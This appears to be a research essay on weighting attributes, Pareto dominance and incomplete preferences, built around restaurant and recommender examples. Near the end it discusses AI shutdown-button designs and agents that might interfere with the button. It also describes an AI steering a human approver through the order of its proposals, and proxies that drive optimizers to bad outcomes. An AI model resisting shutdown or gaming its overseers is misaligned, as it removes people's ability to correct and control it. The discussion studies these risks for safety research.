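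Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gives a theorem about the average loss from using equal weights instead of the true ones. It assumes k uncorrelated predictors with true weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and a forecaster who uses 0.5 for all of them. Wainer puts the expected loss at k/96 of the variance in the outcome. This seems to be a slip, because the squared difference between 0.5 and a true weight averages 1/48, which makes the loss k/48. The loss is still small. With three predictors, the true weights explain 81% of the variance on average and equal weights explain 75%.

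Wainer requires the predictors to have the right signs and to correlate positively with each other, and advises dropping any predictor whose direction is unclear. The correlation requirement is crucial because it limits the share of explainable variance that is lost. If the errors in the weights are independent, the expected loss for k predictors is k/48 whatever their correlations, although Wainer describes the loss as smaller when predictors are correlated. More positive correlations instead increase the variance there is to explain, so the same loss is a smaller share of it. For two predictors, the loss is about 5% of the explainable variance when their correlation is 0.5, 8% when it is 0, and 45% when it is −0.9.

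The restaurant's two value functions, 2m + s and m + 2s, are affected even more strongly than a comparison with equal weights would suggest. For normally distributed attributes with equal spread, the figures are:

| Correlation between x and y | 2x + y with x + y | Pairs ranked the same way | 2x + y with x + 2y | Pairs ranked the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 94% | 0.93 | 88% |
| 0 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.80 | 80% |
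| −0.9 | 0.57 | 69% | −0.36 | 38% |

When x and y have a correlation of −0.9, options that are good on x are nearly always bad on y. The sum x + y then varies little, while the difference x − y varies a lot, and an equally weighted score does not depend on that difference. Two owners who agree on every direction but disagree about which attribute counts double would rank most pairs of plans in opposite orders.

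Chowdhury and Thorngate (2014), in *Decision rules and correlated features*, simulated choices among 6, 12 or 24 options with 4, 8 or 16 features. They counted how often simple rules picked the same option as the true weights. Equal weighting was the best of six simple rules when features were uncorrelated, and all six improved as the correlation rose. Correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 raised the rate of matching choices by 20% or more. Adding options lowered this rate, partly because choosing the second-best of 24 options counts as a failure even if it is almost as good as the best. They didn't test negative correlations.

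### What a ranking of the weights adds

A designer who can rank the weights can use that ranking instead of equal weights. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (Barron and Barrett, 1996) compared three formulas that turn a ranking into numerical weights. All three were surprisingly good at finding the best option, and the rank order centroid formula was the most accurate.

The centroid is the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For the recommender's four attributes, the most extreme sets that fit put all the weight on the first attribute, split it equally between the first two, split it equally among the first three, or split it equally among all four. Averaging these gives 52% for well-being, 27% for diversity, 15% for engagement and 6% for revenue. In an earlier example, well-being fell by 0.1 and the other three attributes rose by 5, and the ranking alone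 wasn't enough to tell whether this was an improvement. With centroid weights, it is a clear improvement of about 2.3. This result relies on the assumption that the more extreme weights are unlikely, which the designers didn't state.

For ten uncorrelated attributes with weights spread evenly between 0 and 1, ranking the attributes by weight raises the correlation with true value from 0.87 to about 0.98. In this case, the best guess is evenly spaced weights, not the centroid. The ranking therefore closes most of the remaining gap with 22 bits instead of 60.

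*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight such formulas with a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited from real people. The "sum reciprocal" method came closest. For four attributes, it gives weights of 44%, 27%, 18% and 11%, which are flatter than the centroid weights. However, people may start from equal weights and adjust too little, as the research on splitting attributes suggested, so a formula that matches their stated weights could be reproducing their bias. The benefit of asking for more than a ranking also depends on how accurately people answer. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated people whose judgments were right on average but contained random errors, and found that the advantage of asking for ratios between weights varied with the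 size of those errors.

### Dominance in natural data and in Tetris

Equal weights and centroids are guesses about the sizes of the weights. Another approach is to make no guess and count how often the true weights couldn't have changed the answer. Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, did this for 51 data sets from fields including medicine, economics and sports, each with 3 to 21 attributes. The task was to say which of two objects scores higher on some outcome, such as the return on a house. Şimşek fitted a linear rule to each data set and checked how many of its decisions followed from the signs of its weights alone, or from their signs and order.

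Signs alone decided 25% of pairs on average, with a median of 16% and a range from 0% to 91%. That is much more than the 0.2% for ten independent attributes, presumably because attributes in real data tend to rise and fall together and pairs often tie on some of them. Adding the order of the weights raised the average to 58%. Şimşek calls this second test "cumulative dominance", and it is the same as the running-totals test in the last section.

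When Şimşek reduced each attribute to "high" or "low", the averages rose to 51% for signs and 87% for signs plus order. These figures are less impressive than they look, because rounding hides small losses. Rounding also reduced how often the linear rule picked the right object, from 79% to 74%.

Şimşek also measured how accurate people would be if they followed dominance where it existed and flipped a coin otherwise. On the unrounded data, signs alone gave 77% of the linear rule's accuracy, and signs plus order gave 91%. But flipping a coin for every pair would already give about 63%, because a coin is right half the time and the linear rule only 79% of the time. Signs alone therefore close a bit more than a third of the gap between coin flipping and the linear rule, and signs plus order close about three quarters. Şimşek took the signs from the fitted rule, so the study measures how well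 a person could do with the correct signs. It doesn't test whether people would have known them.

Tetris is a harder test because each decision affects later ones. The player places falling pieces on a grid so that complete rows disappear, and the game ends when there is no room left. Programs that play it usually score each possible placement on a few features, such as how many holes it leaves, and choose the placement with the best weighted sum. *Why Most Decisions Are Easy in Tetris* (Şimşek, Algorta and Kothiyal, 2016) found that one can usually choose well without knowing what weights a good player would use. *The Game of Tetris in Machine Learning* (Algorta and Şimşek, 2017) reports that the median number of possible placements is 17. Eliminating the dominated placements reduces the median to 3, and eliminating the cumulatively dominated ones reduces it to 1. So in at least half of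 positions, the signs and order of the weights are enough to determine the move.

The weights can also be very crude. Until 2008, the best artificial Tetris player used six features that Pierre Dellacherie, a self-described average player, had weighted by hand. Five weights had a size of 1, and the sixth, for holes, had a size of 4. This formula cleared an average of 660,000 rows per game. Later programs with optimized weights reached 35 million and then 51 million rows. However, they also used extra features, and Dellacherie's result came from a stricter version of the game. Even so, a player that must survive for millions of moves probably benefits from more precise weights, because small errors have more chances to add up.

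### Learning the signs first

If signs are so useful, a learning algorithm should do better when it knows them. Lichtenberg and Şimşek (2019), in *Regularization in Directable Environments with Application to Tetris*, developed a method called STEW, for "shrinkage toward equal weights". Ordinary regression picks the weights that minimize squared error on the data. STEW adds a penalty for differences between weights:

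squared error + λ × (sum of squared differences between every pair of weights).

When λ is zero, the method is ordinary regression. As λ grows, the weights move closer together until they are all equal. Most similar methods pull the weights towards zero instead, which makes sense if many features are irrelevant.

We can use their theorem to see how much the signs contribute. Suppose four features have true weights of 3, −1, 2 and −2. Setting all four to zero gives a squared error of 9 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 18. Setting them all to their average of 0.5 gives 17, which is hardly better. But if we know the signs, we can reverse the two negative features so that the weights become 3, 1, 2 and 2. Setting these all to their average of 2 gives a squared error of only 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. Estimating the average from noisy data adds some error, but if the features are uncorrelated, it is only the error of estimating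 a single number.

Results on real data fit this. In one data set, the task was to predict the rents of 2,053 apartments from ten features. Lichtenberg and Şimşek guessed the signs by intuition, for example that warm water raises the rent. Plain equal weights then predicted better than every other method, including STEW, at every sample size. In another data set, on the progression of diabetes in 442 patients, they couldn't guess most of the signs, so they took them from a model fitted to all the data, to imitate a physician's knowledge. Equal weights predicted best with up to 25 patients in the training set but fell behind with more than 40.

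Across 13 data sets, STEW clearly outperformed its main rivals on five and roughly tied on the other eight. When it estimated the signs from the same small samples, its average advantage disappeared, so the gain seems to come from knowing the signs. In simulations where 90% of the features were irrelevant, STEW did worse than methods that can drop features. Including a long list of attributes "just in case" can therefore make predictions less accurate, even if every sign is right.

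In their 2019 work, Lichtenberg and Şimşek built a Tetris player that starts without the signs of its eight features and learns them before anything else. For every possible placement of a piece, it simulates ten short continuations of the game, then plays the placement with the best average result. It also records whether that placement was higher or lower on each feature than most of the alternatives. A feature gets a plus sign once the chosen placements have been higher on it significantly more often than lower, and a minus sign once they have been lower significantly more often than higher. The player chooses its simulated moves by an equal-weight sum of the features whose signs it has already learned, unless a move can clear a row immediately.

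Once all eight features have signs, the player starts to learn the sizes of the weights. It uses STEW with a large λ at first, which keeps the weights almost equal, and reduces λ each round so that they can gradually move apart. In one plotted run, this second stage began in round 36.

This player was compared with several others on a 10 by 10 board, half the usual height. Each player learned from scratch 100 times and played 30 games to measure its progress. Among players not given the signs in advance, the sign-first player learned fastest and ended up best, with a large lead after 400 rounds. It quickly came close to the performance of a player that knew the signs from the start. The same learning method without a separate sign stage was much slower, whether or not it used STEW. The sign stage alone was already strong early in training.

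One of the losing methods was CBMPI, the algorithm behind the record of 51 million rows. It had 170,000 simulated moves per round, 50 times the sign-first player's maximum but far below the 8 million its developers used. The sign-first player's advantage was therefore in learning quickly from little experience, and the result doesn't show that it would win with unlimited data. All of these methods also learn from the number of rows cleared, a clear measure of success that has no equivalent for human values as a whole.

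### What happens near the frontier

Most of this evidence comes from options that nobody had optimized. Patients don't arrive with symptoms that trade off against each other, and most placements of a Tetris piece are bad. Equal weights work here because they reliably separate options that are good overall from options that are bad overall. Once an optimizer has removed the bad options, the remaining choices are the ones equal weights handle worst.

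For example, suppose x and y are uncorrelated and normally distributed, and we keep only the 1% of options with the highest x + y. Among these options, the sum varies very little, while the difference x − y varies as much as before. An option with a mediocre x remains only if its y is exceptional, so the correlation between x and y is now about −0.82. If we keep only one option in a million, it is about −0.93. The correlation between x + y and the true value, 2x + y, falls from 0.95 among all options to 0.68 in the top 1% and 0.49 in the top millionth.

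With two attributes, x and y, if the options on the Pareto frontier are sorted by increasing x, y must fall at every step, since otherwise one option would dominate another. The rank correlation between x and y on the frontier is therefore exactly −1, regardless of how they were related in the original pool. With more attributes, some pairs of attributes can still rise together.

Equal weights remain a good way to choose from a random pool, even when selection is strong. In a pool of a million, the option with the highest x + y still gets 95% of the possible gain on average. The Oregon graduate students had already been admitted by a committee that saw the same three predictors, and predictions from equal weights still had a correlation of 0.48 with their later ratings. Wrong weights become a problem when an optimizer can create its own options by converting one attribute into another, because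 it can then keep moving along the frontier in whichever direction scores higher under those weights.

Suppose the restaurant serves 400 meals with a satisfaction of 5, and its budget lets it gain 1.1 points of satisfaction for every hundred meals it gives up. An optimizer that weights a hundred meals and a point of satisfaction equally makes every such exchange, since 1.1 is more than 1, and ends with no meals and a satisfaction of 9.4. This raises the equal-weight score from 9 to 9.4, but if the owner's true value is 2m + s, where m is meals in hundreds and s is satisfaction, that value falls from 13 to 9.4. If the exchange rate were 0.9, the same optimizer would give up as much satisfaction as it could to serve more meals.

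The loss from using equal weights depends on the shape of the frontier. If the budget is x² + y² ≤ 100, each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more of the other, and an optimizer with equal weights chooses about 7.07 of each. That state scores 21.2 under 2x + y, and the best feasible state scores 22.4. On a frontier this curved, the optimizer stays away from the extremes, but on a nearly straight one, a small error in the weights can move it all the way to one end. We can't tell from high correlations in prediction tasks which kind of frontier a powerful optimizer would face.

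## What should be done when direction gives no verdict?

Near the frontier, guessed weights can push an optimizer to an extreme, so a designer may prefer not to guess. But the system still has to do something when neither of two options dominates the other.

Standard utility theory avoids this problem by assuming completeness, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) developed a version of the theory without this assumption, which he called "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. People violate some of the others too, but Aumann accepted those as standards of rational choice, while he doubted that rationality requires a definite ranking of every pair.

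When some options can't be ranked against each other, there may be no best option, meaning one at least as good as every alternative. The economist Amartya Sen therefore distinguished the best option from a maximal one, which no available alternative beats. One of his illustrations is Buridan's ass, the donkey in the fable that starves between two haystacks. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks, neither is best, but both are maximal. Starving is not maximal, because either haystack beats it. As long as preferences don't run in a circle, any finite set of options contains at least one maximal option to choose.

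### Unranked or equally good?

Unranked options are easily confused with equally good ones, since in both cases neither option is better than the other. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes them with the small-improvement argument. In her best-known example, which *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (2022) retells, someone has no preference between a career in philosophy and a career in law. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary in one would settle the choice. If it doesn't, the careers are unranked. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) contrasts a choice between two pots of ten dollars, where one extra dollar clearly matters, with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where it might not.

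The restaurant's plans pass the same test. Plan P serves 300 meals with a satisfaction of 5, and plan Q serves 200 meals with a satisfaction of 6. Let Q+ be Q with its satisfaction raised to 6.5. The directions rank Q+ above Q, so if P and Q were equally good, Q+ would also have to rank above P. But Q+ still serves 100 fewer meals than P, so the directions don't rank Q+ against P. P and Q must therefore be unranked rather than equally good.

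A person can consistently prefer Q+ to Q while leaving P unranked against both. They would be inconsistent if they called P and Q equally good, preferred Q+ to Q, and still denied that Q+ is better than P. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) similarly conclude that such cases arguably threaten rational choice only if the ranking is supposed to be complete.

A designer can face an unranked pair for two reasons. The owner may have an exchange rate in mind that nobody has asked about. A few questions about weights could then settle the choice, and asking is probably better than any rule for choosing without an answer. Or the owner may have no exchange rate, and asking may create one, much as arbitrary digits changed the prices that students stated for keyboards and wine.

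### Three rules and three plans

If nobody can supply the missing weights, there are three main rules to choose from. The system can pick any undominated option, keep the status quo unless something dominates it, or fill the gap with arbitrary weights. With P, Q and Q+ available, m for hundreds of meals and s for satisfaction, they lead to these choices:

| Rule | If the restaurant now runs P | If the restaurant now runs Q |
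|---|---|---|
| Pick any undominated plan | P or Q+ | P or Q+ |
| Keep the current plan unless another dominates it | P | Q+ |
| Maximize m + s | Q+ | Q+ |
| Maximize 2m + s | P | P |

Picking any undominated option requires no weights or baseline, but it allows terrible trades. A restaurant with 200 meals and a satisfaction of 6.5 could switch to 201 meals and a satisfaction of zero, because the extra meal keeps the old plan from dominating the new one.

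In 1986, the economist Truman Bewley proposed a rule of keeping the status quo, usually called inertia. Under this rule, people who can't put exact probabilities on events accept a change only if it is an improvement under every probability they consider reasonable. If we replace the unknown probabilities with unknown weights, we get the no-weights version of the one-sided rule, with the current state as the baseline. Inertia rules out the switch to 201 meals, but it also rules out giving up one meal for three points of satisfaction. The choice also depends on where the restaurant starts, as the table shows.

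Arbitrary weights rank every pair of options except exact ties, whatever the starting point, but the ranking depends on the guessed weights. The restaurant should run Q+ under m + s and P under 2m + s, even though nobody has learned anything new about what the owner wants.

### From A+ to B to A

A rule that permits any undominated option can also lead to losses that no weights would justify. Suppose the restaurant runs Q+ and a consultant proposes switching to P. Neither plan dominates the other, so the rule permits the switch. Later, the consultant proposes switching from P to Q, and the rule permits that too. The restaurant now serves as many meals as it did under Q+, but satisfaction is half a point lower.

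In general terms, the agent went from A+ to B and then to A, even though it prefers A+ to A. Philosophers call this a money pump, because the difference between A+ and A could be a fee that someone else collects. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, notes that this is a poor way to exploit anyone, since nothing forces the victim to make the second trade. The restaurant might keep P. But if a system makes millions of choices, a loss that its rule merely permits will probably happen eventually.

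Fixed weights prevent the money pump because every switch must raise the score, and A scores lower than A+. Inertia stops it at the first step because P doesn't dominate Q+.

An agent that follows inertia also never ends up with something dominated by an option it turned down. Suppose it turned down Y while holding X, and later ended up with Z. It switches only to options that dominate what it has, so Z is at least as good as X on every attribute. If Y dominated Z, Y would also dominate X, and the agent would have accepted Y.

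This guarantee covers only direct offers. Suppose the restaurant runs Q and can reach Q+ only by way of P, for instance by running a cheaper menu for a month to save for a better oven. An agent following inertia would refuse the first step, because P doesn't dominate Q. An agent that planned ahead could compare Q+ with Q directly and accept the detour. But it would have to commit to the whole plan, because once it was at P, it would have no reason under inertia to go on to Q+.

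An agent can also block the pump by remembering which options it has turned down. Thornley suggests that the agent should never choose anything it likes less than one of those options. After giving up Q+ for P, the restaurant could not then accept Q, although it could have accepted Q if Q+ had never been available. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, as long as those preferences are transitive, the agent knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can predict its later choices.

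Memory gives an agent much more freedom than inertia does, because the agent can explore and take the detour through P. But it has to keep a record of everything it has turned down, and the record prevents only sure losses. The agent could still go from 6.5 points of satisfaction to zero for one extra meal, since the new plan isn't worse than the old one on every attribute.

Gustafsson objects in principle to relying on memory. When the restaurant is choosing between P and Q, Q+ is no longer available, and Gustafsson holds that only the options still open should affect a choice. On this view, the mistake was the first switch, which could lead to something worse than Q+ but not to anything better. Gustafsson therefore recommends precaution, which means avoiding any path that might end in something worse than you could have secured and can't end in something better.

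Precaution blocks the simple pump, but Gustafsson constructs another that works because of it. Suppose the restaurant runs Q+ and knows it will get four offers in this order:

1. 200 meals with a satisfaction of 6
2. 200 meals with a satisfaction of 5.5
3. 300 meals with a satisfaction of 5
4. 300 meals with a satisfaction of 4.5

Accepting any offer ends the sequence, and refusing all four leaves the restaurant with Q+. We can work backward from the last offer to find what a cautious owner does. The fourth offer is unranked against Q+, so the owner might accept or refuse it. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave the owner with the fourth, which is worse, and can't lead to anything better than the third, so the owner would accept the third. The second offer is then a choice between 200 meals at 5.5 and 300 meals at 5, which are unranked, so the owner might accept or refuse it. Refusing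 the first offer could therefore leave the owner with the second, which is worse, and can't lead to anything better than the first. The cautious owner accepts the first offer and ends up half a point worse off than if they had refused all four.

An owner who follows inertia refuses all four offers and keeps Q+. The pump works only if someone facing two unranked options could choose either, and a fixed rule for such cases prevents this. Gustafsson would reply that rationality can't require anyone to stick to such a rule when the remaining options don't favour it. He may be right, but Thornley points out that the question for AI is what advanced systems will actually do, and a system can follow such a rule whether or not rationality requires it.

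### The order of improvements

Inertia prevents losses, but it doesn't determine which improvement comes first, and the order can matter a lot. The recommender starts with ad revenue and engagement quality both at 2, content diversity and community well-being both at 6, and some unused budget. Suppose one team raises revenue first. Each small increase dominates the state before it, so inertia permits all of them until the budget runs out, with revenue at about 4.9. Another team starts with diversity and raises it from 6 to about 7.5 before the budget runs out.

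Both end states dominate the start and lie on the Pareto frontier, so neither dominates the other and neither team can go any further. If true value is the plain sum of the four attributes, the first team raised it from 16 to 18.9 and the second to 17.5. The directions don't reveal that difference, and inertia prevents the second team from correcting it.

Whoever controls the order of proposals therefore has a lot of influence over the result. Suppose an AI system proposes changes and a human approves only those that make nothing worse. A system optimizing for revenue can propose revenue increases until the budget is gone, and the human will have no grounds to reject any of them.

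A designer could loosen the rule by comparing each change with the starting state instead of the current one. The team that raised diversity could then trade some of it for revenue, as long as diversity stayed at 6 or above. But this brings back the money pump. Suppose the restaurant started with plan R, with 200 meals and a satisfaction of 4. The plans Q+, P and Q all dominate R, so a rule that only compares each plan with R permits the switch from Q+ to P and then to Q. The restaurant can lose everything it has gained since the start, though it can't fall below R. Comparing with the current state prevents this loss, but it also locks in whatever arbitrary choices produced the gains.

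### Gambles between unranked outcomes

Uncertainty makes unranked options harder to handle, because a gamble can look better than another even when none of its possible results beats what the other would have given. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, introduced the best-known puzzle of this kind, opaque sweetening. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, describes it with two closed boxes. Someone has tossed a fair coin to decide which box contains a voucher for a ski trip and which contains a voucher for a beach holiday, then added $20 to the larger box. You can't rank the two trips, and $20 isn't enough to change that:

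| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | Ski trip + $20 | Beach holiday + $20 |
| Regular box | Beach holiday | Ski trip |

A simple argument for the larger box is that it gives you the same even chance of each trip as the other box, plus $20. But suppose you could look inside. If the coin landed heads, you would be comparing a ski trip plus $20 with a beach holiday, and you would have no preference. The same is true if it landed tails. You already know that full information wouldn't lead you to prefer the larger box, so it seems odd that you must prefer it now.

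Doody shows that four plausible principles can't all be true if people may leave some outcomes unranked:

- You should be indifferent between two gambles that give the same outcomes with the same probabilities.
- You should prefer a gamble whose result is better however the coin lands.
- If you prefer X to Y and are indifferent between Y and Z, you should prefer X to Z.
- You need not prefer a gamble if its result is never better than the alternative's, however the coin lands.

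Without the $20, the larger box would be a gamble with the same chances as the regular box, so the first principle makes you indifferent between them. The second makes you prefer the larger box with the $20 to the same box without it. The third then makes you prefer the larger box with the $20 to the regular box, which contradicts the fourth.

Hare cautiously sides with the larger box. Every reason for taking the regular box is an equally good reason for taking the larger one, which also has $20 in it. Bader, in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), also holds that people should compare the chances of good outcomes even when some outcomes are unranked. The multi-utility rule from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's theorem also ranks the larger box higher, since every utility function that values the extra $20 gives that box a higher average.

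Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, offer a more formal argument. Suppose you can't rank an apple and an orange, but a dose of poison is clearly worse than either. If a fair coin decides whether you get the apple or the poison, you surely don't care which side of the coin goes with which. The same is true of the orange and the poison. Now consider four gambles with three equally likely results:

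| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| Second gamble | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| Third gamble | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| Fourth gamble | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by a swap between poison and a fruit, so you should be indifferent between them all. The first and fourth gambles differ only by a swap between the apple and the orange, so you should be indifferent to that swap too, even though you can't rank the two fruits. If the same goes for the ski trip and the beach holiday, the coin flip in Hare's puzzle doesn't matter, and the $20 is the only relevant difference between the options.

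This argument assumes transitivity and the sure-thing principle, which tells you to ignore any result where two gambles give you the same thing. Someone who thinks the fourth of Doody's principles is obvious could reject one of those assumptions instead. But Doody argues in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* that any plausible theory that includes the fourth principle violates transitivity, which exposes anyone who follows the theory to a more serious money pump than the one from A+ to B to A.

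Repeating the choice gives another reason to take the larger box. Over 10,000 independent tosses, someone who always takes the larger box gets $200,000 more than someone who always takes the regular one. Their totals of ski trips will typically differ by about a hundred, as will their totals of beach holidays, so the first person gets about $2,000 extra for each trip that differs. Someone who can't rank the two trips when $20 is at stake may still find it easy to choose when the difference is about $2,000 per trip.

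Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, raises a related problem with a shopper who wants more apples and more oranges but has no exchange rate between them. A gamble offers equal chances of gaining four apples and losing two oranges, or gaining four oranges and losing two apples. On average, it adds one apple and one orange, which looks like an improvement. But the shopper doesn't prefer either result to keeping what they have. Lederman finds it plausible that nobody should prefer a gamble to what they already have if they prefer none of its possible results, and gives up the standard independence axiom to keep this principle.

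Francis and Gustafsson think the principle puts too much emphasis on overall rankings. In their example, one job pays $160,000 with 35 days of vacation. The alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The first job is better than the gamble's average on both counts, so someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably choose it, even without preferring it to either of the gamble's possible outcomes. This seems convincing if value is linear, but the directions alone don't establish that. They leave the shopper's gamble unranked, because under some increasing utility functions, losing two apples lowers utility more than gaining four raises it.

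A one-sided rule that requires every possible result to be at least as good as the baseline would refuse both the shopper's gamble and a swap of the regular box for the larger one. A designer can allow the swap by comparing the chances of reaching each outcome instead of comparing results toss by toss. This still requires only the directions, but a particular attribute could end up lower than it would have been.

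### Would capable agents fill in the gaps themselves?

Whether a system can leave options unranked matters in practice for AI safety. Thornley has proposed building an agent that has no preference between having its shutdown button pressed and not pressed, so that it has no reason to interfere with the button. Indifference would not be enough, because any small advantage on one side would give the agent a preference. An agent that left the two options unranked could still lack a preference despite small advantages, but only if it continued to leave them unranked over time.

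Many researchers have argued that a sufficiently advanced agent's preferences wouldn't stay incomplete. They cite theorems that supposedly show that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will choose dominated strategies, meaning ones that are worse than others available to it. They reason that an advanced agent would avoid such strategies, so it would maximize expected utility, which requires complete preferences. Thornley went through the theorems and found that none of them proves the claim about dominated strategies. The best known, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, assumes completeness. So does the complete class theorem, one of the few that mention dominated strategies.

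John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that gaps in an agent's preferences lead it to play dominated strategies, which would give a capable agent a reason to close them. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) replies with a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent considers whole plans, keeps those that no other plan beats, and rules out any that would have been beaten by a plan available earlier. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule avoids sure losses, even under uncertainty, without choosing against its preferences.

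An agent that follows such a rule may still end up acting as if its preferences were complete, which Petersen calls trammelling. If the restaurant passes up Q+ for P and then unexpectedly gets an offer of Q, the rule requires it to keep P, so it looks to an observer as if the restaurant prefers P to Q. Petersen shows that this can't happen if no new options appear along the way. When new options do appear, trammelling is limited. Suppose the options fall into groups, and the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. The agent's choice then remains open among at least as many options as there are groups.

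That limit doesn't apply to an agent that knows only directions, because dominance doesn't sort options into such groups. The restaurant's plan R ranks below both P and Q, so it would have to share a group with both, but P and Q can't share a group because they are unranked against each other. Petersen also shows that an agent's choice stays open among options that are unranked against each other and that no other option beats. This result does apply, and those options include the ones on the Pareto frontier.

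How much freedom is left below the frontier depends heavily on the number of attributes. Suppose an agent with a memory has turned down 999 random options with independent attributes. The formula for undominated options implies that with two attributes, more than 99% of new random options are worse than something it has already turned down, so it can't choose them. With ten attributes, the figure is about 24%.

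In a comment on Petersen's article, Wentworth objects that Petersen has defined the problem away. On Wentworth's reading, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. An agent that happened to pick a plan where the button stays unpressed would stop people from pressing it. Petersen compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay and water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay all along.

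The mule example seems right about preferences, but Wentworth seems right about safety, since people need to know what the agent will do after it has chosen. Suppose the agent can accept a small loss to make it less likely that someone presses the button. Accepting the loss scores higher on utility functions that give an unpressed button a higher value, but not on those that give a pressed button a higher value, so the two options are unranked. An agent that may pick any undominated plan is therefore free to interfere. Inertia would forbid this, provided the status quo is leaving the button alone.

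## How good an outcome does a direction-only rule guarantee under strong optimization?

Inertia stops an agent from making any attribute worse, but it might also keep the agent from doing much good. A strong optimizer with all the directions right and the weights wrong is only guaranteed to end somewhere on the Pareto frontier, and that point can be far worse than where it started. If it also follows a one-sided rule, it can't end in a worse state than it started in, though it may stop well short of the best feasible one.

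### Right directions, wrong weights

Cross and colleagues model optimization with a power parameter that starts at zero, where each state of the world keeps its original probability. As the power rises, the expected value of the proxy never falls, and in the limit nearly all the probability lands on states close to the proxy's maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × proxy value), where k is the power, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two states start out equally likely and have proxy values of 0 and 1, the second has a probability of 73% at k = 1 and 99.3% at k = 5.

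Let η (eta) be any level of true value that a designer would be unhappy with. Cross and colleagues call a proxy η-catastrophic if increasing optimization power eventually brings expected true value down to η or lower, whatever the starting probabilities and whichever optimizer is used. They prove that if the feasible states are bounded, so that no attribute can rise or fall without limit, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists if and only if some point on the Pareto frontier has a true value of η or less.

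One half of the proof first shows that any strictly increasing proxy reaches its maximum on the frontier, because every state below the frontier is dominated by a feasible state, which scores higher on the proxy. Some optimizers go straight to that maximum, so if the proxy is η-catastrophic, the maximum must be worth η or less.

For the other half, pick a frontier point worth η or less. In the restaurant, this might be 1,000 meals with a satisfaction of zero. Score every plan by the smaller of m − 10 and s − 0, where m is hundreds of meals and s is satisfaction. The chosen point scores 0. Any other plan that scored 0 or more would have at least as many meals and at least as much satisfaction, so it would dominate the chosen point. No feasible plan does, so the chosen point is the only maximum. This score isn't quite a tradeoff proxy, because raising only the larger of the two differences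 leaves it unchanged. Most of the full proof is about adjusting the score slightly so that every improvement raises it but no other feasible state scores as high as the chosen point.

Suppose the restaurant can carry out any plan with m² + s² ≤ 100, where m is meals in hundreds and s is satisfaction, and the owner's true value is m + 2s. The best plan is worth 22.4. The worst point on the frontier, 1,000 meals with a satisfaction of 0, is worth 10. A proxy can therefore reward both meals and satisfaction but still lead a strong optimizer to a result worth less than plan P (300 meals with a satisfaction of 5), which is worth 13.

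The recommender's worst frontier points are those where one attribute uses the whole budget, such as ad revenue at 10 and everything else at zero. These points are worth 10, compared with 16 at the start and 20 at best. One proxy that leads to the revenue-only point is A + (B³ + C³ + D³)/1000. It rises with every attribute, but engagement, diversity and well-being add so little to it that the optimizer always gains by converting them into revenue. A proxy that counted only revenue would lead to the same point, so including the other three attributes doesn't improve the worst case.

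Including them does rule out the worst state, in which all four attributes are at zero, because that state isn't on the frontier. Cross and colleagues prove that a tradeoff proxy can push value all the way to its minimum only if some feasible state neither dominates nor is dominated by any other. They consider such worlds possible but not very natural. There are also worlds where no tradeoff proxy does any damage, such as those where every attribute can reach its maximum at once, and they consider these equally unnatural.

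A proxy with the right directions guarantees more than one that matches the true value function in most states but may have any value in the rest. Cross and colleagues also study this second kind, using an example in which two trains approach a junction with two switches. The humans value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes the trains crash. A proxy that agrees on the first three settings but gives the crash a 1 is right about 75% of the states, yet an optimizer will choose the crash. If states vary continuously, a stricter standard doesn't solve the problem. However small the tolerated error, and however rarely a proxy may exceed it, some proxy meets the standard and still peaks at the worst possible state, because a thin enough spike covers almost none of the state space. A proxy with the right directions can't rank the crash highest if some other setting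 is at least as good on every attribute and better on safety.

### How bad are typical weights?

Cross and colleagues emphasize that they have proved only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one. Estimating that likelihood would require a probability distribution over proxies, which their model doesn't include. The proxy with the cubes is contrived.

Ordinary weighted sums do much better on the recommender's budget. An optimizer that maximizes a weighted sum sets the attributes in proportion to their weights, so a proxy with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 ends at a true value of 18.3. If the proxy counts revenue four times as much as each of the others, the result is 16.1, barely above the starting value of 16, and at five times it is 15.1. If designers drew each weight at random between 0 and 1, the optimizer would end below the starting value about 14% of the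 time. However, this budget has a strongly curved frontier, unlike the straight one on which the restaurant gave up all its meals.

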